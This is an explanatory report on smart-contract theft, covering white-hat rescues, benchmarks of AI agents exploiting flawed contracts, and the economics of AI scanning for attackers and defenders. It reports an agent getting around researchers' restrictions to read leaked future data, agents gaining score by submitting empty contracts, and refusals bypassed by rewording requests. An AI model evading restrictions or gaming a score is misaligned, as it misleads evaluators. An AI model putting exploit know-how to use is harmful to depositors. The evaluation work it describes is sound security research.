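A proper success rate would need a list of attempts, including failures, which people have good reasons not to publish. A failed rescuer may have shown a thief how to take the money, and may have broken the law. Robinson and Konstantopoulos are unusual in having written about their own failed rescue. Successful rescuers have a good story and a reputation to gain, so a collection of their accounts would suggest that rescues nearly always work. One such account, linked from Code4rena's *Expert profile* of samczsun, describes how a protocol's team and members of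 its community rescued $27 million at Sorbet Finance from an attacker.

Some successes are also missing, because a private report that leads to a quiet fix may never become public. These fixes could easily outnumber the rescues. The published cases therefore probably overstate how often white hats beat thieves to the money and understate how active white hats are overall.

Nomad gives one rough measure of how much money comes back when many people rush in without any agreement. They returned $32 million within days, about 17% of the loss. Some of them may have intended a rescue from the start, and others may have become nervous afterwards. Customers waited more than three years after the theft before Nomad's operator agreed, in December 2025, to return money to them under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay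 Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025).

### Which of these would work against faster attackers?

Advance consent would help at least as much against a fast attacker as against a slow one, and probably more, because nobody has to decide during the emergency. Safe Harbor already extends its permission to bots, so an automated rescuer doesn't have to wait for a person to answer a message. Rescuers can complete identity checks after the money is safe.

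A published emergency contact can also save time. Lien's rescuers lost hours because they couldn't tell who the developers were, and a contact could have reduced that to minutes at almost no cost. But a contact who is asleep is little help against an attack that takes 12 minutes, like the one on Drift, unless the protocol has already decided what others may do without asking.

The rescue window is the condition most likely to disappear, because attackers can often close it by combining their steps in one transaction. The DAO and Nomad thieves also gave others time by leaving most of the money behind at first. A better-prepared attacker would take everything at once, leaving nothing for white hats to secure first. But even a faster attacker can't shorten a delay built into the protocol's own rules, like the one that held The DAO's stolen ether for four weeks.

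If races become harder to win, finding flaws before anyone attacks will matter more. Private reporting works well when a team is there to respond, but a flaw like Lien's in a contract whose owners never reply is harder to handle. A white hat then has to leave the money exposed or take it without permission, and Safe Harbor doesn't protect them if they take it. That limit is reasonable, because if protocols let strangers empty their contracts whenever they found a flaw, anyone caught stealing could claim to be rescuing the money.

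## How well do AI agents exploit smart contracts in tests?

AI agents can exploit many flawed contracts without human help, at least when someone has told them which contract to attack. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in which contracts researchers choose, how many attempts they count and how much they tell the agent. Success also depends on the model, and developers have since released stronger models than any in these tests.

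### Repeating past thefts

Most tests give an agent a contract that a hacker once stole from, on a copy of the blockchain from just before the theft, and check whether the agent can steal from it too. Gervais and Zhou tested the agent A1 this way on 36 thefts from April 2021 to April 2025.

A1 connects a general-purpose language model to six tools. Four of them fetch the contract's source code, recover the settings it launched with, read its current state, and strip out comments and unused code. The fifth runs the model's draft exploit on a copy of the blockchain, and the sixth converts any proceeds into the chain's own currency. An exploit counts as a success if it ends with more of that currency than it started with. If it fails, A1 returns the reason to the model, which can revise the exploit, with up to five test runs in total.

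The feedback is a large part of why this works. In one case, A1's first draft failed because it lacked a permission. The second draft fixed that but found no market for the tokens it had gained. The third cashed them in with the protocol itself for 2.36 ether.

Gervais and Zhou ran six models twice on each of 36 thefts, and at least one run succeeded for 26 of them. Their headline rate of 63% covers only the 27 thefts they took from an existing test set called VERITE, of which A1 reproduced 17. ItyFuzz, a conventional tool that tries huge numbers of inputs, reproduced 37%. A1's other nine successes must be the nine thefts that Gervais and Zhou added themselves. Those may have been easier, so 63% is probably a fairer figure than 26 out of 36.

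A1 gets credit for an exploit if any of 12 runs worked, but 124 of all 432 runs succeeded, or 29%. The best model, o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of its runs, and the weakest in about 15%. Five of the 26 exploits earned almost nothing, while one, of the protocol Uranium, brought in 92% of the simulated total of $9.33 million.

Xiao and colleagues ran a much larger test on the 405 contracts in SCONE-bench. To count as a success, an exploit had to gain at least 0.1 of the chain's main coin, usually worth a few tens or hundreds of dollars. They tried ten models, with eight attempts each, and at least one attempt succeeded on 207 contracts (51%).

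Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) achieved the highest rate on a large set in *EvoPoC*. Their system reproduced 85 of 88 past thefts, or 97%. It gives the language model a three-layer knowledge base covering how different kinds of protocol work, how they fail, and which general techniques turn a failure into a profit. Before running an exploit, it also checks whether the plan could reach the flaw and make money. The 85 successes combine results from several models. The best single model, o3, reproduced 79.

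To see how much the knowledge base contributed, Liang and colleagues removed parts of it and ran EvoPoC with GPT-5:

| Knowledge available | Flaws found (of 88) | Flaws exploited (of 88) |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers | 82 | 69 |
| No layer on exploit techniques | 80 | 1 |
| None | 16 | 0 |

The last row shows that EvoPoC doesn't work without its knowledge base, but that result is a poor measure of what GPT-5 can do alone. Xiao and colleagues' agent used GPT-5 without such a knowledge base and still exploited several contracts.

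The knowledge base might contain answers to the test. Liang and colleagues say they kept the 88 thefts out of it and stored only general patterns. But thieves often copy each other, so a general description of one attack can come close to describing another.

### Thefts the models could not have read about

A model may also have learned the answers in training, since people publish detailed accounts of most large thefts. Researchers can largely rule this out by testing a model only on thefts that happened after its training cutoff.

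A1's results provide little evidence on this point. Only three of the thefts it reproduced happened after June 2024, when o3-pro's training data end, and o3-pro succeeded on two of them. EvoPoC's set has only four cases from after the training cutoff that Liang and colleagues give for GPT-5, and EvoPoC exploited all four.

Xiao and colleagues found 34 contracts in SCONE-bench that thieves had robbed after March 1, 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them (56%) for up to $4.6 million, with two contracts accounting for 92% of the money. Opus 4.5 had more recent training data, so the researchers tested it only on the 20 contracts robbed after June 1, and it exploited 13.

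These rates are no lower than the 51% for the whole collection, which suggests that memory wasn't the main reason for the agents' success. Xiao and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that AI agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits autonomously. They had left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or deception, and a person had already picked out the vulnerable contract in every case.

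CyberChainBench suggests that remembering past thefts has a modest effect on agents' scores. Huang and colleagues compared 455 older thefts with 86 from 2025 or later. Claude Opus 4.7's score for finding flaws fell from 36.3% on the older thefts to 20.9% on the newer ones, but its score for exploiting them fell only from 44.9% to 38.8%. The exploitation task identifies the flaw for the agent, so remembering it is no advantage.

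The true gap may be larger for some models, because their training data may include some of the newer thefts. Huang and colleagues state that all 86 newer thefts happened after every model's training data ended. But the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reports that training data ends in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, both of which CyberChainBench tested.

#### Zero out of 110

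In the strictest of these tests, by contrast, five agents had six hours for each of 22 thefts, and none produced a profitable exploit. The test, from *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026), used only thefts from after mid-February 2026, by which time all the models tested were already out or just being released. But when the task was only to find the flaw, the best agent found it in 13 of its 20 graded cases.

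Peng and colleagues report that some agents spent most of their time reading code and looking up balances without settling on a plan. Others gave up after several failed transactions or could not put the necessary steps together.

A score of exactly zero is surprising, because nearly every agent could find the fairly simple flaws in six of the 22 contracts. Opus 4.6, one of the five models, also scored 37.4% on exploitation in CyberChainBench, although there it was given the flaw's location and a tool that measured its profit. SCONE-bench's agents started with the source code, a list of balances and a million coins, while Peng and colleagues' agents had to gather the data and prepare the tokens themselves. Their result is good evidence that early-2026 models did badly with little support, but weaker evidence that they would have failed with better tools.

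A few months later, a newer model did far better on a similar set. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts involved in thefts reported after January 1, 2026. With eight attempts per contract, Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12.

#### Flaws nobody had reported

Finding new flaws is the best evidence that an agent isn't relying on memory. Xiao and colleagues' agents found two new flaws in a scan of 2,849 contracts. EvoPoC reported 21 in projects on a bug bounty platform, and developers confirmed or fixed 16 of them.

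Liang and colleagues say that this helped to secure $70.6 million. That figure is the total held by the affected projects, including $32 million in a project whose developers had acknowledged the flaws but not fixed them. The bounties totaled $2,900, which is probably a better guide to how serious the flaws were.

### Is it harder to find a flaw or to use it?

OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built EVMbench to test these abilities separately. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three tasks based on flaws from 40 audits. Most of the flaws come from public auditing competitions.

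- In the detection task, the agent reviews a project's code and scores a point for each flaw that the human auditors had also found.
- In the patching task, it has to fix the flaw without breaking anything else.
- In the exploitation task, it has to drain money from contracts on a private blockchain, and a program checks the balances.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploitation, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports lower top scores at launch for the other tasks, with 45.6% for detection and 41.5% for patching.

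OpenAI suggests that agents do best at exploitation because the goal is clear and they can keep trying until the money is gone. When asked to find flaws, they sometimes stop after the first. EVMbench concludes that finding flaws is the main obstacle, and one of its experiments supports this. Peng and colleagues report that an agent's exploitation score rose from 65.2% to 95.7% when people gave it hints.

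However, the tasks use different flaws. At launch, the detection task had 120 and the exploitation task had 24, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*. If the 24 were easier than average, agents could score higher at exploitation than at detection without being better at it. The private blockchain is also almost empty, so agents never have to deal with the many other protocols that a real exploit might involve.

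#### Twenty cases of price manipulation

*Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, from the investment firm a16z crypto, reports the opposite result in a test on 20 past cases of price manipulation on Ethereum. The agent used GPT-5.4 and ordinary programming tools. It was told to look for price manipulation but not how the manipulation worked, and to succeed it had to make a simulated profit of more than $100.

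At first the agent succeeded in 10 of the 20 cases. Then the researchers discovered that it had read blockchain data from after the date of the test, including records of the real thefts. After they cut off that access, it succeeded in only 2. They had to close another gap after the agent got around their restrictions and reached later data again.

The researchers then wrote general guidance based on the 20 thefts and gave it to the agent, which raised its score to 14 out of 20. That score is best seen as an upper limit, because the guidance covered every type of flaw in the test, while someone robbing a new contract would have guidance only from other thefts.

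In every failed case, the agent correctly identified the flaw but made a mistake afterwards. In one case, it missed the step that would have made the theft worthwhile. In another, it looked for the profit in the wrong place. In a third, it found the right strategy but gave up because it underestimated how much it would earn.

#### Why the two tests disagree

The type of flaw probably explains much of the disagreement. If a contract fails to check who is calling it, noticing the missing check is most of the work of exploiting it. Price manipulation takes several trades of the right sizes in the right order, and even the people who robbed bZx in 2020 made only about half of what they could have.

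CyberChainBench complicates this explanation. Its exploitation score is the average share of the real thief's profit that the agent took, and GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 43.7%. It scored 39.8% on cases labeled easy, which need a single step, and 50.5% on those labeled medium, which typically involve several steps and a flash loan. The best models' exploitation scores did not fall steadily as difficulty increased, although Huang and colleagues write that all models did steadily worse. The difficulty labels came from a language model's estimate of how long each exploit would take to write, which may not be what makes a case hard for an agent.

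Both detection and patching were harder than exploitation in CyberChainBench, as they were in EVMbench. The best scores were 37.5% for detection and 23.4% for patching. A patch is harder to write than an exploit that has to work only once, because it must also preserve everything else the contract does. Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of the patches also let ordinary customers continue using the contract.

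### Why EVMbench's numbers differ

The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark* gives the original EVMbench scores, 72.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 31.9% for GPT-5, from when the benchmark included 120 smart contract flaws. OpenAI now gives 71.0% and 33.3%, respectively, with 117 flaws.

The scores changed exactly as they would if OpenAI had removed one of the 24 flaws in the exploitation task, one that GPT-5.3-Codex had exploited and GPT-5 had not. Agents can get partial credit, so GPT-5.3-Codex would have gone from 17.33 points out of 24 (72.2%) to 16.33 out of 23 (71.0%). GPT-5 would have kept its 7.67 points, and its score would have risen from 31.9% to 33.3%. So neither model seems to have improved or got worse between the two versions.

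Some of the flaws in the set may not be real. OpenZeppelin reviewed the entries that models were least likely to have seen in training and judged that four "high-severity" flaws could not be exploited. All four came from code for Tempo, a payments blockchain. One supposed attack relied on a subtraction producing a huge number instead of a negative one, but the contract's version of Solidity stops the transaction when that would happen.

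OpenZeppelin sells audits, so it has some interest in finding fault with a test of automated ones, but its technical objections are specific enough for others to check. An agent that correctly ignored the four entries would lose about 3 points out of 100 on detection. That could change the order of agents with similar scores, as OpenZeppelin says, but it could not explain why GPT-5.3-Codex scored more than twice as high as GPT-5 on exploitation. OpenAI's total has since fallen by three, though OpenAI didn't explain why in its announcement.

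Repeating the test changes the scores far more than either of these corrections does. When Peng and colleagues ran the exploitation task themselves, GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41% and 50%, depending on how much reasoning they allowed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 61%. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% on the lowest reasoning setting and 29.2% on the highest. Most of these scores probably come from a single attempt at each task, so a difference of several points between two models is very weak evidence that one is better.

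### What raises and lowers the scores

| Test | What the agent had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 22 thefts from 2026 | A copy of the blockchain, basic tools, six hours | 0% |
| a16z crypto, later data cut off | The type of flaw | 10% |
| CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5 | The type of flaw and its location, 30 minutes | 43.7% of the thieves' profit |
| SCONE-bench, thefts after training | Source code and balances, eight attempts for each of three models | 56% |
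| A1 on VERITE | Six tools, 12 runs across six models | 63% |
| a16z crypto, with guidance | Advice drawn from the same thefts | 70% |
| EVMbench, GPT-5.3-Codex | An almost empty private blockchain | 71% |
| EvoPoC | A knowledge base, several models | 97% |
| SCONE-bench in 2026, Mythos Preview | Eight attempts | 100% (12 of 12) |

These percentages can't be ranked because each test used different contracts and a different definition of success. But the conditions in the middle column affect how well each result applies to a real attacker.

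Every test in the table used contracts with a known flaw, so a 56% success rate does not mean that an agent could rob 56% of the contracts on a blockchain. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their main test therefore can't show whether an attack would be profitable.

Leaked answers inflate a score. The clearest example is the a16z crypto test, where four fifths of the successes disappeared when the researchers fixed the leak and reran it. Faulty scoring can also inflate a score. An early version of CyberChainBench gave agents some credit for any program that compiled, and agents earned it by submitting empty contracts. Huang and colleagues then changed the rule so that only profit counted.

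Allowing multiple attempts also raises the score, but real attackers can try more than once too. If an agent has a 20% chance of exploiting a contract on each independent attempt, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. An attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the blockchain as often as they can afford to, and use only the version that works. The result after eight attempts is therefore a better guide to whether a contract is safe than the result after one. Pooling the results of ten models is harder to justify, though an attacker could in principle use several.

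Time limits, by contrast, can make tests understate what agents can do. CyberChainBench stopped agents after 30 minutes and SCONE-bench after an hour, while a thief could let an agent run for days. More time doesn't always help, as Peng and colleagues found with a six-hour limit. It seems most likely to help an agent that is already making progress. In CyberChainBench, agents typically made no profit for many steps, then found something that worked and took nearly everything within a few more steps.

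An agent's tools and instructions can also limit its performance. Peng and colleagues tested the same models in different software. In five of six comparisons, an open-source program scored higher at finding flaws than the developers' own software, by up to 5 points. At a16z crypto, the agent originally had to make $10,000 to succeed. It often decided this was impossible and stopped, even when the real thief had taken over $1 million. When the researchers lowered the target to $100, it kept going longer and succeeded more often.

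Refusals lower test scores but may not slow attackers down much. The a16z crypto agent sometimes refused to write exploits until the researchers reworded the request and explained its purpose. Huang and colleagues switched off safety filters where they could in their main tests, so their scores are closer to what the models can do. An attacker can also use an open-weight model, which its developer can't monitor or withdraw. One such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 36.6% on exploitation in CyberChainBench, about 7 points below GPT-5.5.

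### Did exploit revenue double every 1.3 months?

Xiao and colleagues calculated that the money AI agents could take in their simulations had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. They tested models of different ages on thefts that happened after the models were trained, and plotted the total each model took against its release date. Over the year, the total rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, an increase of nearly ten doublings.

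The calculation is right, but two contracts account for most of the final total. Without them, it would be about $370,000. If neither contributed to the original $5,000, that would be about six doublings in a year, or one every two months. The number of contracts that agents could exploit grew more slowly still. Xiao and colleagues say it rose from 2% to 56% of the 34, presumably from one contract to 19, which is a little over four doublings, or about one every three months.

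The amount of money an agent can steal is a useful measure because attackers care about that, not how many flaws they can exploit. In tests on a contract called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 looked for other places where the same flaw had left money exposed. A count of successes would treat the two as equal. But a dollar total also depends on which contracts were robbed that year and how much they held, neither of which depends on the agents.

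Cheng and colleagues updated the estimate in May 2026, using only Anthropic's models and the 12 newer contracts. They give a doubling time of 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and 0.7 months for those since. Here too, much of the growth may come from one contract, Truebit's. The real thief took about $26 million from it, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could exploit it. Mythos Preview took $35 million in total and the next best model about $20 million, so the trend depends heavily on when a model first exploited Truebit.

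Cheng and colleagues write that the trend has evidently not reached a plateau. But it has little room to continue on these 12 contracts, because Mythos Preview exploited all of them and a better model could only take more from each. Researchers can add contracts that hold more money, but that would raise the total even if the models stayed the same.

The trend also can't continue for long outside the test. If $35 million doubled every 0.7 months, it would reach about $5 trillion in a year, but Gervais and Zhou put the total deposited in DeFi at just over $111 billion. Real thieves would run out of flawed contracts well before reaching that total, because they can rob each contract only until it is empty, and other thieves and white hats are looking for the same flaws.

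So the doubling time describes one year's test results but is a poor basis for predicting losses. The improvement was real, though. Within about a year, agents went from exploiting almost none of the contracts from recent thefts in SCONE-bench to exploiting more than half. Six months later, the best model succeeded on every case in a newer, smaller set.

### Results for newer models

Mythos Preview's May 2026 result seems to be the latest score for exploiting smart contracts that any developer has published. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* concludes from a broader set of tests that the model was much better than earlier ones at exploiting flaws in code. It adds that scores on many of the older tests were too close to the maximum to show this clearly.

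Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and reports in their system card that they have the best overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released by then. The four cyber tests named in the card's summary all concern ordinary software. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes a more recent test on smart contracts, published in November 2026, in which agents reviewed code that human auditors at the security firm Dedaub had already examined. That test measured only whether agents could find flaws, not whether they could exploit them.

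Published exploitation scores therefore come from models that newer ones have surpassed. The low scores are probably the most outdated. The agents that failed on all 22 thefts in Peng and colleagues' test used models from February 2026 or earlier, and a16z crypto ran its test before it had access to Mythos Preview. Nobody seems to have repeated either test with a late-2026 model, so it isn't known how often such a model would still fail.

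## When does scanning contracts with AI pay, and for whom?

Attackers spend a lot searching contracts where the agent finds nothing, and tests on previously exploited contracts leave out that cost. Xiao and colleagues measured it in 2025 by running agents on thousands of contracts with no known flaws.

### Two flaws in 2,849 contracts

About 9.4 million contracts launched on Binance Smart Chain, a blockchain similar to Ethereum, between April 1 and October 1, 2025. Xiao and colleagues narrowed these to 2,849 recently traded tokens with readable source code and at least $1,000 available to trade against. On October 3 they ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 once on each contract, using private copies of the blockchain. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated revenue.

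GPT-5, the cheaper of the two models, cost $3,476 to run, or $1.22 per contract. The two exploits yielded an average of $1,847 each, or $3,694 in total. That leaves $218, which is about 6% of the cost, or 8 cents per contract. The exploits had to average $1,738 to cover the cost of the search.

The flaws were worth about $2,500 and $1,000, so losing either one would have turned the profit into a loss:

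| What the scan turns up | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both flaws | $3,694 | $218 profit |
| Only the larger | About $2,500 | About $1,000 loss |
| Only the smaller | About $1,000 | About $2,500 loss |
| Both, with the larger at its June peak | About $20,000 | About $16,500 profit |

The last row uses Xiao and colleagues' estimate that the larger flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to trade against. The popularity of one obscure token on the day of the scan therefore changed the potential profit by many times the reported amount.

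Two finds are also too few to show how common such flaws are. A 95% confidence interval for the share of contracts in which the agent would find one runs from about one in 11,800 to one in 390. Even if similar scans found two flaws on average, about 41% would find one or none, and most of those would lose money.

The $3,476 covers only the model fees, not the work of building the agent and preparing the contracts. At $1,000 a day, the expert rate in the earlier example, $218 would pay for less than two hours of that work. The agent also started with a million coins of simulated currency and had no rivals. Xiao and colleagues call the result a proof of concept that profitable autonomous exploitation is technically feasible. That is fair as long as "profitable" means only that the revenue exceeded the model fees.

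But the scan probably missed some flaws. Xiao and colleagues say it costs $1.22 to scan a contract "exhaustively". That word is too strong, because each model made only one attempt per contract, and even ten models with eight attempts each had exploited only about half of the contracts in SCONE-bench. A newer model would probably find more flaws, since the strongest one Cheng and colleagues tested exploited all 12 of their more recent cases. Nobody seems to have published the cost of a comparable scan with a newer model, so it's unclear whether the extra flaws found would justify any higher fees.

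### What became of the two flaws

The larger flaw was in a token that pays its holders a share of every transaction. The developers had added a function to estimate these rewards but forgot to make it read-only, so calling it credited the caller with extra tokens. Xiao and colleagues tried to reach the developers through contact details in the source code but got no answer. They were arranging a rescue with SEAL when an independent, anonymous white hat recovered all the money at risk and returned it to its owners.

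The smaller flaw was in a service for launching new tokens. The service collected trading fees, part of which belonged to a recipient named by each token's creator. If the creator hadn't named anyone, the contract didn't check who was claiming the money. The researchers found no way to contact the developer. Four days after the agent found the flaw, a real attacker exploited it and took about $1,000.

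Both flaws were basic mistakes, a missing keyword and a missing check, which may explain why other people found them so quickly. Nobody knows whether those people used AI. Either way, the simulation credited the agent with the full value of both flaws, while a real attacker would have had to compete for it. An attacker who waited more than four days would have missed the $1,000 and lost money on the whole scan.

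### A formula for the profit

Gervais and Zhou offer a more general way to calculate whether scanning pays. Their formula resembles the one for human attackers, but it adds the chance of being too late:

expected profit per contract = (ρ × P × S × R) − C

- ρ (rho) is the share of contracts that have an exploitable flaw. Gervais and Zhou didn't measure this, and instead tried values from 0.1% to 1%.
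- P is the chance that the agent finishes before the attack window closes, after a given delay.
- S is the chance that the agent produces a working exploit for a flawed contract, which was 54.2% for o3-pro, their best model.
- R is the average revenue from a successful exploit, counting no more than $20,000 for any one of them.
- C is the cost of analyzing one contract. They use the 95th percentile of their model fees, a level that only one run in twenty should exceed, and add $3 for infrastructure.

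The scan of 2,849 contracts fits the same formula. The agent found a usable flaw in 0.07% of contracts, which stands in for ρ × P × S. Multiplying that by $1,847 gives about $1.30 per contract, and subtracting $1.22 leaves the 8 cents.

The $20,000 limit on revenue has a large effect. A1's 26 simulated exploits averaged about $359,000, but nearly all of that came from Uranium. Gervais and Zhou had good reason not to let one theft decide the result. However, a few very large thefts account for most of the money stolen from DeFi, so a formula that limits the revenue it counts can't measure what an attacker might gain from such rare finds.

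#### When does o3-pro stay profitable?

According to the paper's abstract and main text, o3-pro remains profitable when one contract in 1,000 is flawed and the search starts 30 days late. But according to the caption of the figure that plots these results, it remains profitable with that delay only when six in 1,000 are flawed.

The paper's other numbers are enough to rule out the first answer. For o3-pro, P × S is 46.5% with no delay and 21.0% after a week. Suppose that every exploit earned the full $20,000 and that the 95th-percentile fee was $3, the figure Gervais and Zhou use later in the paper, which makes the total cost $6. When one contract in 1,000 is flawed, the profit per contract is then:

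- with no delay, 0.001 × 0.465 × $20,000 − $6 = $3.30
- after a week, 0.001 × 0.210 × $20,000 − $6 = −$1.80

So o3-pro would be losing money after a week, even with the highest revenue the formula allows, and a longer delay can only increase the loss. The caption's 0.6% is at least possible. The true cost is probably also higher than $6, because o3-pro's average fee was $3.59, and a 95th percentile should normally be above the average.

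The paper is just as inconsistent about faster, cheaper models. The break-even rate is 0.3% of contracts for one of them in the text, at least 1% for the group in the abstract, and far more than 1% in the caption. These figures support the claim that scanning pays only if flaws are common enough and the search starts early, but they don't establish a precise threshold.

### Why attackers break even at $6,000 and defenders at $60,000

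Gervais and Zhou's most striking result comes from a simpler calculation, in which one attacker and one defender both have A1. Each pays $3 per contract, and each has an even chance of reaching a flaw first. The attacker takes the full value of the exploit, V, while the defender earns a bounty of 10%. If one contract in 1,000 is flawed, the expected profits per contract are:

- attacker: 0.001 × ½ × V − $3
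- defender: 0.001 × ½ × 0.1 × V − $3

The attacker breaks even when V is $6,000, and the defender breaks even when V is $60,000. This tenfold gap is due entirely to the bounty share, the only difference between the two formulas. With a 1% bounty the gap would be 100-fold, and with a 100% bounty there would be no gap.

The dollar amounts are less reliable than the ratio. The $3 cost leaves out the $3 for infrastructure that Gervais and Zhou included in their profit formula. Adding it would double the thresholds to $12,000 and $120,000. The thief's threshold is also based on keeping everything stolen, although thieves often keep half or less. Keeping half would raise that threshold to $12,000 at the original cost and reduce the ratio to five.

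Gervais and Zhou conclude that defensive scanning risks becoming "economically unsustainable" unless bounties approach the full value of an exploit or defenders' costs fall tenfold. This may well be true for outsiders who scan other people's contracts for bounties, but it doesn't follow for the people whose money is in the contract.

#### Owners are in a different position

A protocol's owner who finds a flaw in its contract avoids the whole loss, not just a tenth of it. The owner's threshold in the same calculation is therefore $6,000 plus the cost of repairing the flaw. If the repair cost $20,000, scanning would pay for itself once $26,000 was at stake. The owner can also scan before launch, when nobody else can get to the flaw first. The $6,000 then falls to $3,000, assuming that the agent finds the flaw and that a thief would otherwise have exploited it.

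| Who is searching | Share of the exploit's value gained | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Thief who keeps everything | 100% | $6,000 |
| Thief who keeps half | 50% | $12,000 |
| Outside bounty hunter | 10% | $60,000 |
| Owner of a live contract | 100% | $6,000 plus the repair |
| Owner before launch | 100% | $3,000 plus the repair |
| Honest outsider, no bounty | 0% | No value is high enough |

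Owners can also lose more than the thief takes. According to the bug bounty platform Immunefi, hacked projects' tokens fell by a median of 61% over the following six months, and each project lost at least three months of work. Immunefi compares its median payment for a critical flaw, $20,000, with an average loss of about $25 million, but comparing a median with an average exaggerates the gap. The median theft in 2024 and 2025 was $2.2 million, or 110 times the median payment. Immunefi earns money when protocols offer bounties, and the thefts and the reported flaws involved different projects, but a ratio that large leaves plenty of room for error.

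The assumed rate of one flawed contract in 1,000 may also be too low for complex protocols. About half of the active bounty programs on Immunefi turn up at least one critical flaw each year. An agent wouldn't find all of these flaws, and a program usually covers many contracts, but a protocol with a bounty program still has much more to gain from a scan than the owner of a randomly chosen token.

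The people who run a protocol usually don't own most of the money in it. Depositors bear the loss, and an anonymous developer who has moved on may not care. Neither developer in Xiao and colleagues' scan could or would respond, and nobody had offered a bounty. In cases like these, the bounty hunter's $60,000 threshold doesn't apply, because they can't break even however much money is at risk. The depositors have to rely on someone willing to work for nothing, as the white hat who returned the money from the larger flaw seems to have done.

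#### A scan is only part of an owner's cost

A thief can ignore every suspected flaw that doesn't produce money in a simulation. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* that this gives attackers an advantage, because defenders have to check all of an agent's findings by hand. They write that defenders often used to spend more expert effort on a contract than any attacker could justify, which helped keep contracts safe.

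*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) divides a defender's costs into five parts: finding suspected flaws, confirming them, showing how much harm they could do, preparing a fix, and getting it reviewed and released. AI has made the first part much cheaper, but people still do much of the rest. The paper is about ordinary software, where confirming a flaw can take a long time.

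The owner of a smart contract can test a suspected flaw the same way a thief would, by trying an exploit on a private copy of the blockchain. If the exploit works, it confirms the flaw and measures the damage, so the owner has to pay for a repair only when the flaw is real. But a suspected flaw that the agent failed to exploit might still be usable by a better agent or a skilled person, so an owner can't dismiss it as safely as a thief can. If checking these unconfirmed flaws takes a day of an expert's time, at $1,000, the scan itself is a tiny part of the bill. The total would still be small for a protocol holding millions, but not for a token with $1,000 to trade against.

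*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), which models the contest between attackers and defenders, emphasizes the difficulty of fixing flaws once they are found. Attackers can adapt at once, while defenders have to turn each discovery into a change that doesn't break anything else. In DeFi that change may be impossible, since many contracts have no proxy that would let developers replace the code. Scanning such a contract before launch is worth far more than scanning it afterwards.

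### What happens when prices fall?

If the cost per contract fell from $3 to 30 cents, the attacker in Gervais and Zhou's calculation would break even at $600 and the bounty hunter at $6,000. Many more small contracts would then be worth robbing. The saving would hardly matter to an owner with a large sum at stake, because a scan already costs little compared with a repair or a theft.

The cost of finding exploits with AI may be falling more slowly than one estimate implies. Xiao and colleagues found that the median amount of text a model had to process to produce a successful exploit fell by 70% across four generations of Claude models, released over about six months. They conclude that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same computing budget. That would be right if every run succeeded, but in their own scan only 2 of GPT-5's 2,849 runs did, and nearly all of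 the money went on the others. Processing less text in successful runs saves little unless the unsuccessful runs also get cheaper or the agent succeeds more often.

Cheaper scans also attract competitors. The flaws the scan found were worth $3,694 in total, barely enough to support one searcher. If two people had run identical scans and each had won half, both would have lost about $1,600. If the cost fell by 90%, to about $348 per scan, ten people could run the scan and split the proceeds, and together they would make the same $218 profit. This competition can use up most of the savings from cheaper scans, leaving searchers little richer even though the owners of flawed contracts are in more danger.

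#### Searching for the same flaws

AI tools seem to lead different people to the same flaws. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau, who works on Linux security, says the project's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day in early 2026. He says most of the recent reports were correct, and that every day the list now gets reports of the same bug from two different people, which never happened before. A contributor to a mailing list hosted by the security project Openwall (2026) describes the same pattern, and another argues that everyone should treat a flaw found with a language model as already public.

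Lee (2026) reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the bug bounty platform HackerOne received more submissions in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, and 130% more than a year before. Duplicate reports are especially common for open-source code, where several researchers run AI scanners on the same files.

These reports all concern ordinary software, but smart contract code is just as easy to inspect, and each of the two flaws in Xiao and colleagues' scan soon drew someone else's attention. Duplicates hurt bounty hunters badly because a platform usually pays only for the first report. Rival searchers also reduce a thief's chances. With ten equally fast searchers instead of two, the thief in Gervais and Zhou's calculation would be first one time in ten, and the break-even value would rise from $6,000 to $30,000.

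#### The odds of winning aren't fixed

Giving each side an even chance of finding a flaw first is a simplification. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) models white hats and thieves who choose how hard to search, with their chances of being first depending on their effort relative to their rivals'. In this model, a larger bounty for severe flaws leads white hats to search harder, so they beat thieves more often. A larger bounty therefore both pays the honest finder more and makes the thief's search less profitable.

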